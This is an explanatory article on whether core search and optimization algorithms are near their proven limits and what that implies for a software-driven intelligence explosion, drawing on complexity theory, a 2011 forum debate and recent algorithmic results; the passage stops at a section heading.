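# Are core search algorithms near their limits, and can every major part of AI software be sped up?

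## What is the argument that near-optimal algorithms would prevent an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast AI progress in which AI systems improve AI, so that each advance helps produce the next. The British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

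The argument can start from a much more modest AI than Good's. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a sceptical essay, begins with an AI only slightly better than its makers at designing AI. That system should be able to design one better than itself, and so on. This is called recursive self-improvement, and Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveyed the forms it might take and the computational limits on it. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the word "FOOM" for the fast, local jump in ability that might follow, and much of the older debate is about whether an AI would "go FOOM". Even less dramatic versions would have large effects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

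An AI could improve itself through better hardware or better software. Better hardware means new chips, which take factories and time to make. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays fixed and the AI gets more out of it by finding training methods that need less computation or writing code that runs faster. This could in principle happen quickly, because a new program can spread to existing machines as soon as it is written. But software can only improve as far as better algorithms exist, and some computer scientists think that for many basic tasks there are none left to find, or none that are much better.

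### What "near optimal" means

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, and its running time is the number of steps it takes as a function of the size of its input. For example, a program might have to sort 1,000 different numbers by comparing two at a time. A crude program compares every number with every other, making 499,500 comparisons. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, then merges the sorted halves. It needs at most 8,977 comparisons in total. For a list of *n* numbers, merge sort's count grows roughly as *n* times the logarithm of *n*. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* says this growth is slow enough to make sorting just about any amount of data feasible.

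Any program that sorts 1,000 numbers by comparing them two at a time needs at least 8,530 comparisons on some inputs. The numbers can arrive in 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 different orders, and the program has to tell all of these apart. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2 to the power *k* orders, and 8,530 is the smallest *k* that is enough. This result is a lower bound, a proof that no algorithm of a stated kind can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. Merge sort comes within about 5% of the bound for 1,000 numbers and closer still on longer lists. It is asymptotically optimal, meaning that as inputs grow, no algorithm of the same kind can beat it by more than a constant factor.

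A constant factor is a speed difference that does not depend on the size of the input. For example, two programs can both run merge sort, but one can be three times faster on inputs of every size because it uses the processor's memory better. Theorists normally ignore such differences, but they matter to anyone paying for the computer. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, careful code and specialised hardware can bring gains of several orders of magnitude without changing how running time grows with input size.

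An algorithm is optimal only for a particular problem, among methods of a stated kind, and by a particular measure. The lower bound for sorting by comparisons doesn't apply to radix sort, which never compares two numbers. It files them into bins digit by digit, and for numbers of a fixed length its running time is proportional to *n*. The choice of measure can also mislead. Quicksort, another standard method, has a much worse worst case than merge sort but is usually faster in practice.

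### What "search" means

A search algorithm looks through possibilities for one that meets a goal. That definition covers very different activities, and people often switch between them when they make claims about the limits of search.

One kind of search is finding a record that is already in memory, such as a customer's entry in a database. This is the clearest case of search being close to its limit, because standard methods meet the lower bounds on the work required.

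The limits on searching through moves or plans are much less settled. The program generates the possibilities as it goes, and they multiply with each step. In a game with 30 legal moves at each turn, looking six moves ahead means 729 million sequences. Programs therefore use heuristics, which are rules or learned estimates that guide the search towards promising moves without guaranteeing the best one. *Many common problems are NP-hard and why that matters for AI* describes the usual tradeoff, in which heuristics often give good-enough answers but finding the optimal answer takes exponentially more computation. The quality of the heuristic makes an enormous difference, and a proof about exhaustive search has little bearing on how good a heuristic can be.

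Training an AI model is also a search, for good values of the adjustable numbers in the model. A large neural network has billions of these numbers, and training consists of repeatedly measuring the network's errors on examples and changing each number slightly to reduce them. No known theorem gives the minimum computation needed to train a model of a given ability, and results about looking up records don't carry over to training.

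Training is also only one part of the software. A modern AI system depends on its training data, the network's architecture (including attention, which relates the words in a text to one another), the optimizer that adjusts the network's settings, and the low-level code that runs all this on chips. It also depends on later training by trial and reward, the methods for running the finished model, the tools that let it act as an agent, and the evaluations researchers use to check whether a change has helped.

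### The argument as a commenter gave it

On 24 April 2011, the mathematician John Baez published a blog post about whether he should work on environmental problems or the safety of future AI. Members of LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI risk, responded in a thread called *What To Do*. A commenter, apparently the user JoshuaZ, complained that people who told stories of AI going FOOM tended to assume massive improvements in software and gave too little attention to what theoretical computer science implies about such improvements.

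The commenter began with the conjecture, which most theorists believe, that some problems have answers that are easy to check but no efficient general method of solution. Someone objected that an AI would rarely need exact solutions, and the commenter partly agreed. The commenter also argued that a self-improving AI would presumably try to improve the algorithms it uses all the time, but that for some common procedures, such as finding greatest common divisors and linear programming, the known algorithms are already close to the best possible, on typical inputs as well as on the worst ones. The AI therefore could not rely mainly on rewriting its software and would also need better hardware, which is hard to get without either some exotic manufacturing technology or the cooperation of many people with chip factories.

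The first example, finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, is a good one because little room for improvement remains. The greatest common divisor is the largest number that divides both. Euclid's method, more than 2,000 years old, divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. Starting from 1,071 and 462, the remainders are 147, 21 and zero, and the last nonzero remainder, 21, is the answer. Faster variants exist for very long numbers. Any method has to read all the digits, and the best ones take longer than that only by a factor that grows very slowly as the numbers get longer.

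Linear programming is a shakier example. It means finding the best plan when the goal and the limits are all simple weighted sums, as when a factory decides how much of each product to make from limited stocks. The commenter admitted that the situation there was "more complicated", and AI settled one of the field's big open problems in November 2026. Even without that result, the example also counts against the argument. In the discussion under an earlier LessWrong post, *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, somebody asked why linear programming had become so much faster over the previous few decades if it was so close to its optimum. The answer was that people had drastically improved the constant factors. But an AI with a fixed stock of chips benefits just as much from a program that runs 1,000 times faster if the speedup comes from constant factors.

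Asked for more examples, the commenter offered multiplication and several operations on matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices by the schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps. The best method known at the time needed slightly fewer than *n*^2.4, and no method can need fewer than *n*², because there are that many entries to read. The commenter concluded that there was little room for improvement. But for matrices with 10,000 rows, *n*^2.4 is about 40 times as large as *n*², and nobody had proved that an *n*² method was impossible. The commenter also noted that the theoretically best method was useless in practice, because its constant factor was so large that simpler methods were faster at any realistic size.

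Matrix multiplication is a more relevant example than greatest common divisors or linear programs, because large language models spend most of their computation on it and almost none on the other two. Even if nobody ever finds a faster way to multiply matrices, a new training method could still produce an equally able model with a tenth as many multiplications, which would cut the cost of training to a tenth. A limit on a basic routine restricts how fast it runs each time but leaves room to reduce the number of runs a system needs, and most of what AI researchers do affects that number.

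### The reply

Another commenter in the *What To Do* thread accepted that some problems have near-optimal algorithms, but saw no reason to expect this of most problems "weighted by practical impact". In 2011, people were far better than computers at a huge range of useful skills, so the known algorithms for those skills were clearly far from the best possible. The human brain is probably not the limit either. Humans are the first species on Earth clever enough for civilisation, and it would be odd if the first design to reach that level were also the best one available.

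The sceptic conceded that human thinking is probably far from optimal, citing our well-known biases among other evidence, but argued that improving on it might not help an AI to improve itself. Recognising faces with a fraction of the resources, for example, would be useful but would not cause an intelligence explosion. Many practical tasks are also computationally hard. Nobody knows an efficient exact method for the general problem of planning the shortest route through a set of cities, or for that of allocating a computer's memory.

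Another participant thought both of them were focusing on the wrong problem. This participant held that the central problem of machine intelligence is induction, or predicting what comes next from what came before, and that induction was nowhere near its limit. Later progress supports this view. Today's language models learn by predicting text, and they have acquired a large share of the skills at which people were ahead in 2011, without needing a better algorithm for finding common divisors. This is strong evidence that the algorithms that mattered most for AI had a great deal of room for improvement in 2011, but it doesn't show how much they have now.

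By the end, the disagreement had narrowed to whether the improvement could come in hours or weeks. The sceptic agreed that AI could probably become much more capable, but said that hard limits on algorithms made a very fast takeoff much less likely, though not impossible. The other side made a rough estimate based on the age of the field of AI, then about half a million hours, and the speed of computer elements, which can operate perhaps a million times faster than human ones. If researchers' thinking speed had been the main constraint, an AI with enough hardware might repeat the field's whole history in hours or weeks. The sceptic answered that a lot of extra thinking might yield very little extra speed. For instance, thousands of hours of work on factoring large numbers could end in a very difficult proof that the existing methods were about as good as any.

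Neither of them had a model of how research effort turns into better software, and hardly anyone did. In a 2010 survey of models of technological speedup, Anders Sandberg found a "notable lack" of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later quoted him. More recent work such as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models the feedback loop mathematically and finds that it might produce an explosion under certain conditions.

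The argument also requires the limit on software improvement to be close to where software already is. *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?* lists a "software fail" as one way an explosion might not happen: an AI could understand its own code perfectly and find that no more effective code exists. But the post points out that an AI could hit such a limit and still be powerful enough to dominate society.

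### The two premises

The argument rests on a claim about algorithms and a claim about systems, and people who make it tend to run them together.

The claim is that core algorithms have little room left for improvement. Its plausibility depends heavily on which algorithms count as core. For basic routines such as sorting, looking up records and finding common divisors, the claim is largely true, apart from constant factors. For the methods by which AI systems learn, plan and run, theorems about sorting don't settle the question, and the evidence has to come from how fast those methods have been improving and whether the improvement is slowing down.

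The claim about systems is that an intelligence explosion needs speedups in every critical component. The 2011 commenter never quite stated this, but the argument fails without it, because a few near-optimal routines would not otherwise prevent progress elsewhere. The claim rests on a sound principle, Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that stays slow limits the speed of the whole. How tight that limit is depends on how much of the total time the slow part takes, and on whether researchers can replace it or use it less.

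## What has been proved about the fastest possible search?

Like the lower bound for sorting, every proved limit on search holds only under certain conditions. A program can sometimes run faster than the limit if it uses an operation the proof doesn't cover or returns a slightly worse answer.

### Looking up a record

Binary search can find a name among a billion alphabetized customer records in at most 30 comparisons. It compares the target name with the middle record, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. Thirty comparisons are always enough because 2 to the power 30 is slightly more than a billion. No method that learns about the records only by comparing names can guarantee fewer. The proof counts possible outcomes, as it does for sorting, and shows that 29 comparisons can single out at most about 537 million different records.

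A hash table avoids this limit by computing a storage location directly from the name. A lookup then usually takes one or two steps, however many records there are, so there is very little room for improvement.

If the records are in no particular order, a program may have to check all billion of them, because any record it hasn't checked could be the right one. On average it checks half. Sorting the records once makes every later search fast, so the billion-check limit mainly matters for one-off searches, such as trying every possible key to a code.

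Quantum computers can search with fewer queries than ordinary computers. In 1996 Lov Grover, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a quantum algorithm that finds one item among *N* with only about (π/4)√*N* queries, or about 25,000 for a billion items. The computer starts with an equal combination of all the items, in which each has an amplitude (a kind of weight) of 1/√*N*. Each query at first raises the correct item's amplitude by roughly 2/√*N*, and the queries continue until nearly all of the weight is on that item. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can improve on √*N* by more than a constant factor, and in 1999 Christof Zalka proved that Grover's constant, π/4, is the best possible.

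Both proofs assume that the program can test an item but cannot see how the test works. Problems with more visible structure can allow much larger gains. Peter Shor's quantum method for factoring numbers, for instance, exploits a repeating pattern in arithmetic and is exponentially faster than trying divisors. In November 2026 an AI proved a conjecture that rules out one kind of large gain without structure. On most inputs, a quantum computer can have at most a polynomial advantage in the number of queries needed to answer a yes-or-no question. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis in 2009, explained the result in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026).

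### Searching a game tree

In a game with *b* legal moves at each turn, looking *d* moves ahead means considering *b*^*d* final positions. Chess has about 35 legal moves per turn, so looking eight moves ahead means considering about 2.25 trillion positions. The standard rule, minimax, scores each final position and works backwards, assuming that each player picks their best move.

Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as minimax while skipping most of the positions. Say the program has found a move that guarantees it a score of 5. It then looks at another move and finds that the opponent has a reply that holds it to 3. It can drop that move without checking the opponent's other replies, because they cannot raise that move's value above 3.

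Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out in 1975 how much this can save. If the program tries the best moves first and *d* is even, it examines 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1 final positions. In the chess example, that is 3,001,249 positions instead of 2.25 trillion.

In a search eight moves deep with 35 choices at each turn, no algorithm can be certain of the score without examining at least 3,001,249 final positions. To show that a player can get at least a given score, a program needs one good move at each of the player's turns but has to consider every reply at each of the opponent's. Four of the eight moves are the opponent's, so this takes 35⁴ = 1,500,625 final positions. Showing that the opponent can hold the player to the same score also takes 1,500,625, and the two sets have one position in common.

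Real programs don't know the best moves in advance. Judea Pearl showed in 1982 that if the final positions have random scores, the number of positions alpha-beta examines grows roughly as *b*^(3*d*/4), and that no other algorithm has a slower rate of growth. In the chess example this is on the order of a billion positions, so good guesses about which move to try first reduce the number by a factor of several hundred.

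These results assume that the program must find the exact minimax score of a tree in which every position is separate. In chess, different sequences of moves often reach the same position, so a program can save work by storing the result. The proofs also don't limit how well a program can judge a position without looking further ahead. If a neural network picks out three promising moves per turn, the program has only 6,561 final positions to consider at a depth of eight. It is no longer guaranteed to find the best move, but if the network's judgement is good enough, it can still play much better than a program that searches exhaustively.

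### Finding a path

A* (pronounced "A star") is the standard algorithm for finding the shortest route between two points. For each junction it reaches, it adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, such as the straight-line distance to the destination. It always continues from the junction with the lowest total. If the estimates never exceed the true remaining distances, A* finds a shortest route.

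Textbooks often describe A* as optimal, and Rina Dechter and Judea Pearl worked out in 1985 what that means. Suppose the shortest route is 100 km long, and A* examines a junction whose distance from the start plus estimated distance to the destination is 90 km. Another algorithm uses the same estimates but skips this junction. A second map is identical except for an extra road from the junction to the destination, exactly as long as the estimate, which creates a 90 km route. Because the other algorithm skips the junction, it returns the 100 km route on both maps and misses the shorter route on the second.

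Any algorithm that guarantees shortest routes therefore has to examine every junction with a total below 100 km. A* examines only these junctions and some with a total of exactly 100 km. The argument requires the estimates to be consistent, meaning that an estimate never falls by more than the length of the road just travelled. It applies only to the number of junctions examined, and only to comparisons with algorithms that search forward from the start using the same estimates.

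A* has to examine fewer junctions when its estimates are better. Early editions of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* illustrate this with a sliding puzzle of eight tiles. For puzzles that take 24 moves to solve, A* generated about 39,000 positions on average when it estimated the remaining moves by counting the misplaced tiles. It generated about 1,600 when it added up how far each tile was from its proper place. The search algorithm was the same both times, so the whole 24-fold gain came from the better estimates. With perfect estimates, A* would go almost straight to the goal. Dechter and Pearl's theorem doesn't limit how good an estimate can be or how little computation it can take.

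### Training as a search

The usual training methods search for settings that give a low error. They compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each setting would change the error, and then adjust all the settings slightly in the direction that lowers it.

Mathematicians have nearly complete results for convex problems, in which the error surface is shaped like a bowl and every local minimum has the lowest possible error. Let *L* measure how quickly the slope can change, and let *R* be the distance from the starting point to the best settings. After *k* steps, plain gradient descent reaches an error at most *LR*²/(2*k*) above the lowest possible. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov found a version with momentum that lowers this bound to 2*LR*²/(*k*+1)².

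Work by Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin led to a lower bound on the error. For any method that uses only gradients, there is a convex problem on which the error after *k* steps is at least 3*LR*²/(32(*k*+1)²), if *k* is less than about half the number of settings. This bound and Nesterov's guarantee both fall in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps, so they differ only by a constant factor. To guarantee an error below a millionth of *LR*², gradient descent needs 500,000 steps and Nesterov's method needs about 1,400, while the lower bound is about 300. Later work closed the remaining gap between the guarantee and the lower bound.

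The best possible rate for convex problems has been known since 1983. This would give the sceptics a strong case if training a neural network were a convex problem, but a network's error surface has many valleys. Finding the lowest point of an arbitrary function with many valleys can take a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of settings. Since networks with billions of settings train successfully, their error surfaces must be much easier to search than the worst case, but nobody has proved exactly how much easier.

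Yair Carmon and colleagues have proved a more modest limit for surfaces with many valleys. It concerns the number of steps needed to reach a point where the surface is nearly flat. In the worst case, halving the acceptable slope multiplies that number by four. Gradient descent already matches this limit. But a flat point can be a bad place to stop, and the limit doesn't predict how capable the resulting network will be.

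A further gap, which seems more important for AI, is that all of these theorems take the error surface as given, while researchers can change it. A different architecture or better training data produces a different surface, on which the same optimizer may find an equally capable model in far fewer steps. The lower bounds do not limit how much easier researchers could make the surface.

### Results about all problems at once

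The best-known theorem about search in general is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimization in 1997. According to the theorem, all search algorithms that never check the same point twice perform equally well on average after the same number of checks, if every possible problem counts equally.

To see why, consider three points, each with a value of 0 or 1, which gives eight possible problems. Whichever point a program checks first, its value is 1 in four of them. If the program finds a 1, each of the two unchecked points is 1 in two of the four remaining problems, so it makes no difference which one the program checks next. The same counting works for any finite number of points and values. Averaged over all possible problems, a program that climbs towards high values does no better than one that heads for low ones.

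The weak point is that the average weights every problem equally. With 1,000 points there are 2^1000 such problems, and fewer than one in 2^100 of them has a description shorter than 900 bits. Almost all of the problems in the average are therefore random tables, in which the values already checked give no clue to the rest. Road maps, chess positions and sentences are full of regularities, and an algorithm that exploits them can beat another on nearly every problem people care about.

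*The Famine of Forte* (2016) gives a related bound on how many problems can favour a given algorithm. If the target is one item in a million, the algorithm can have a 1% or better chance of success per query for at most one in 10,000 possible targets. This is because its average chance across all targets is the same as random guessing, one in a million, so large gains on some targets require losses on others. This bound also counts all targets equally, but the targets people look for are not a random sample.

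Some problems have no fastest algorithm, because for every algorithm that solves them, there is a faster one. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* recounts Manuel Blum's proof of this. The same paper presents a general algorithm by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. It searches for proofs that various programs solve the problem and for proven limits on how long they take, and it spends most of its effort running the program with the best limit. On large enough inputs, it is at most about five times slower than the fastest program whose correctness and speed can be proved.

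*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* explains that the method's drawback is the time it spends searching for proofs. That time doesn't grow with the input, but it may be so long that the method is useless. The asymptotic standard ignores this fixed time, so by that standard a near-optimal algorithm already exists for almost any problem that can be specified precisely. That is a good reason to be careful about arguments that use the same standard to claim that real software has no room to improve.

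### P versus NP

For many of the searches that people most want to speed up, computer scientists have conjectures instead of proofs. The most important conjecture is that P does not equal NP. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.

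Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy because there are only 44,850 pairs to look up, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying every possible one. Tens of thousands of other problems, such as planning the shortest tour through a list of cities, are equivalent in that a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all the rest. These problems are called NP-complete. A problem that is at least as hard as everything in NP is called NP-hard.

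A proof that P does not equal NP would mean that no algorithm solves every instance of these problems exactly in polynomial time. It wouldn't rule out an algorithm that is fast on the instances that come up in practice, or one that gets close to the best answer. A proof that P equals NP might also make little practical difference. An algorithm that takes *n*^100 steps is polynomial, but even with *n* = 2 it would need about 10^30 steps. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) makes the same point about cryptography, almost all of which would become breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

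### The exponential time hypotheses

Even if P does not equal NP, the hard problems might take only slightly more than polynomial time. Theorists therefore adopted stronger assumptions, most of them about a problem called 3SAT. Its input is a list of conditions, each with at most three variables, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* possible settings.

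In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which says that for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(ε*n*) steps. Roughly, a better algorithm might shrink the exponent by a constant factor but no further. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) adds that as the conditions get longer, the best possible exponent approaches *n*, so trying every choice is almost optimal. Hundreds of published lower bounds depend on one hypothesis or the other.

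In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute both hypotheses. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time as 2 to the power of a constant times *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), for conditions of any fixed length. As *n* grows, this exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n*, which would be impossible if ETH were true.

It does so extremely slowly, however. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a formula must be before Anthropic's method beats the best older ones. For counting solutions, with as many conditions as variables, an improved version becomes faster at about 2^420 conditions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. OpenAI's algorithm is no more usable. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found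 that it tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and conditions. Majdoddin also proved that a broad class of methods, including Anthropic's, offers no advantage on general 3SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, so tuning the constants won't make them practical.

Most of the theory that relied on ETH also survives in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues show that theorists can instead use the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(*n*^0.99) steps, or with any other fixed power of *n* below 1 as the exponent. The new algorithms don't contradict it. Under this hypothesis, lower bounds for problems such as colouring a map with three colours still hold, with a tiny loss in the exponent. The fall of ETH has almost no direct effect on estimates of how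 fast practical search could become, but it shows that a limit which most of a field treated as solid can turn out not to exist.

### What computer scientists believe

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled colleagues about P versus NP three times. In 2002, 61% of 100 respondents thought P does not equal NP. The share rose to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Among the 2019 respondents Gasarch regarded as experts, it was 99%. The respondents volunteered, so the polls are not a random sample.

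Since the autumn of 2026, it has been less clear how much weight such opinions deserve. Over the years Aaronson often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2, meaning that the work grows barely faster than the number of entries in the tables. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes OpenAI's proof that it is exactly 9/4. Forecasts of when a proof would arrive have also been wrong. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls thinking in January 2026 that the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about approximate solutions, was 10 to 20 years from a proof, but the proof came seven months later.

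There is also evidence beyond opinion polls that P does not equal NP. Decades of attempts have failed to produce a fast algorithm for any of thousands of equivalent problems. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue of the claim that P does not equal NP. They showed that computing the permanent of a table of numbers requires more than polynomially many additions and multiplications, although computing the very similar determinant does not. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) puts the odds that P does not equal NP at 97% before ETH was refuted, 95% afterward, and 96% after the new proofs.

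Experts disagree about whether AI will soon settle the main question. Aaronson wrote in late November that he felt a proof was "not far", but a week later the blog Computational Complexity advised readers not to expect one soon.

### How many known algorithms are already optimal?

The best attempt to measure how common optimal algorithms are comes from Neil Thompson's research group at MIT. In a July 2022 keynote, *Algorithm Improvement*, Thompson reported on a census of 113 problems drawn from 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. Nearly two-thirds of the problems already had asymptotically optimal algorithms.

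*A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021), a master's thesis that Thompson supervised, compared the fastest known algorithm for each problem with the best lower bound in the literature. The two matched to within a constant factor for 64% of the problems and differed by less than a factor of *n* for another 15%.

This is the strongest general evidence that many classical algorithms have little room left to improve, but the 64% figure needs explaining. Of the 82 problems whose upper and lower bounds were both polynomial, 50 had optimal algorithms. For 32 of those 50, such as finding the longest palindrome in a text, the optimal running time is proportional to the size of the input. Proving this usually takes no deep theorem, because the program has to read its input.

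Another 22 problems had exponential upper and lower bounds. Liu counted NP-hard problems as having tight bounds, which assumes that P does not equal NP and treats all exponential running times as alike. But with 100 variables, an algorithm that takes 2^*n* steps needs about five billion billion times as many as one that takes 1.3^*n*. An exponential problem can therefore count as solved in this survey while still leaving room for a larger speedup than all the improvements in computer hardware so far.

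Liu also acknowledged that textbook problems are likely to be unusually well studied, and left out approximate, parallel and quantum algorithms. None of the 113 entries covers neural network training. Liu did include informed search, the family that contains A*, but listed a lower bound of only *b*^(*d*/2), far below the *b*^*d* positions that a plain forward search may examine.

About 15% of the lower bounds depended on P not equalling NP or on SETH. One of these concerns sequence alignment, the problem of finding the fewest edits that turn one string of letters into another, which biologists use to compare DNA. The standard method takes about *n*² steps, and in 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that a substantially faster one would contradict SETH. With SETH gone, it might seem that this limit has gone too. But their proof only needs a weaker assumption about formulas whose conditions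 can be of any length, and Brunner and colleagues note that this assumption remains open. (Theorists have proved limits of a similar kind for attention in language models.)

Thompson's group has not replaced the original study. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) repeats the 64% figure and cites a 2023 working paper for it. The group's website, Algorithm Wiki, still listed that study as a working paper in 2026. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, May 2026) describes the optimal share as "around half", which is roughly what Liu's figure becomes if the exponential problems are no longer counted as settled.

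Some entries in Liu's table are already out of date. It had only a trivial lower bound for matrix multiplication, and OpenAI's proof now settles the exponent at 9/4. The best exponent known in 2011 was about 2.37. For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the method known then could still be sped up by a factor of about 3, while optimists might have hoped for about 30. Aaronson also reports a new algorithm by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song for finding the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points. Its running time is proportional to the size of the input, which no deterministic method had quite achieved before, and the main ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both problems now belong in the table's optimal column.

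When an exact algorithm has reached its limit, an approximate one may still be much faster. Solving one tour of 85,900 stops exactly took 136 years of processor time. Li and colleagues point to an approximate method that handles 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. But they found that only about 20% of 118 problems had benefited from approximation in this way. Approximation has limits too, and OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture strengthened them. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof implies that, for a whole range of optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation technique is NP-hard.

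Li and colleagues argue that if few classical problems have approximate algorithms with guarantees, then many of the functions that neural networks learn will probably lack guarantees too, since networks also produce approximate answers. That seems right, and it matters wherever a rare error could do serious harm. But a guarantee has to hold for every possible input, including inputs that nobody will ever meet. A network without one can still be right nearly all the time on the inputs that people give it, and the theorems do not establish how much computation that requires.

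## Have algorithms thought to be near optimal been beaten?

Since 2025, researchers and AI systems have beaten several algorithms that most experts thought were about as fast as possible. What these cases imply about other limits depends on whether those limits are proven or only believed. A correctly proven limit always holds for the problem and the kind of program it covers, though people can sometimes get around it by using another kind of program or changing the question slightly. A single new algorithm can refute a limit that people believe in only because decades of attempts to beat it have failed.

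### Shortest paths and the sorting barrier

Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 algorithm finds the shortest distance from one starting point to every other point in a network. It keeps a frontier of points that it has reached but not finished with. At each step it finishes the one nearest the start and updates the distances to that point's neighbours. It therefore finishes the points in order of distance, which also sorts them. Theorists generally believed that finding the distances had to take as long as sorting, about *n* log *n* steps for *n* points, at least for a program that only adds and compares distances. They called this the sorting barrier.

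*Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives a shortest-path algorithm that takes about *m*(log *n*)^(2/3) steps on a network with *n* junctions and *m* roads. This is fewer steps than Dijkstra's algorithm takes when each junction has only a few roads.

Dijkstra's algorithm is slow when it has to keep a large frontier in order. The new algorithm first spreads distances outward from the whole frontier for *k* rounds, without sorting. This settles every junction that is fewer than *k* steps from the frontier along its shortest route. After that, the algorithm needs to keep only the frontier junctions that at least *k* junctions depend on. If *N* junctions depend on the frontier, it keeps at most *N*/*k* frontier junctions. It then splits the problem into smaller ones and repeats these steps on each.

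The gain is small because *k* is only about the cube root of log *n*. For a million junctions, *k* is 2. If both algorithms had the same constant factor, the new one would be about 2.7 times faster at that size, but it is much more complicated and does more work at each step. It is faster only when the cube root of log₂ *n* is larger than the ratio of its constant factor to Dijkstra's. That takes more than 256 junctions if the ratio is two, and roughly 10^38 if it is five.

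In *Implementation and Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm* (2025), Castro, Clementino and de Freitas compared the new algorithm with Dijkstra's on random networks, grids and US road maps. Dijkstra's was typically three to four times faster. On the largest random networks, with about 34 million junctions, Dijkstra's took 22 seconds and the new algorithm took 84. They estimated that their strict version of the new algorithm would be faster only on networks with vastly more than 10^67 junctions.

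In 2024 Bernhard Haeupler and colleagues proved that Dijkstra's algorithm is optimal if the program must also list the junctions in order of distance. The algorithm by Duan and colleagues does not contradict this proof, because it computes only the distances. Nobody had proved that computing the distances alone required sorting, and there was some reason to doubt it. In 1975 Andrew Yao had broken the same barrier for a related problem, finding the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network.

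Algorithms have kept improving since the barrier was broken. A 2023 algorithm had already broken it for networks of two-way roads. *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) points out that this algorithm spent most of its time on preparation, and replaces that step with a faster one.

### Hash tables

Hash tables slow down as they fill up. In the type called open addressing, each record has its own sequence of slots to try, and lookups follow the same sequence. If a fraction δ of the slots is free and the sequences are random, a new record needs about 1/δ tries to find a free slot, or about 100 tries when the table is 99% full.

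In 1985 Yao proved that in greedy tables, where each record takes the first free slot in its sequence, no choice of sequences can beat random ones on average over all the records. Random sequences need about 4.7 tries per record in a table filled to 99%. Yao also conjectured that the slowest insertions in any greedy table would still need about 1/δ tries, where δ is the fraction of slots that are empty.

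Martín Farach-Colton, Andrew Krapivin and William Kuszmaul disproved the conjecture in *Optimal Bounds for Open Addressing Without Reordering* (2025). Their greedy method divides the table into sections of decreasing size. To insert a record, it tries a small group of slots in the first section and moves to the next section only if the whole group is full. The expected number of tries for even the worst insertion grows only as the square of log(1/δ).

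Besides the method that refuted the conjecture, they found a non-greedy one, which sometimes passes over a free slot. Its average number of tries per lookup stays below a fixed constant however full the table gets, which is better than Yao's theorem allows for greedy tables. As *Incremental Open Addressing Has No Time-Space Tradeoff* (2026) explains, a table that never moves its records has to be non-greedy to beat that theorem's limit.

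The difference will be negligible for most programs. Python, for example, enlarges its tables when they are about two-thirds full, so 1/δ is only about 3. The new methods matter for tables that have to run almost full.

### Linear programming and the Hirsch conjecture

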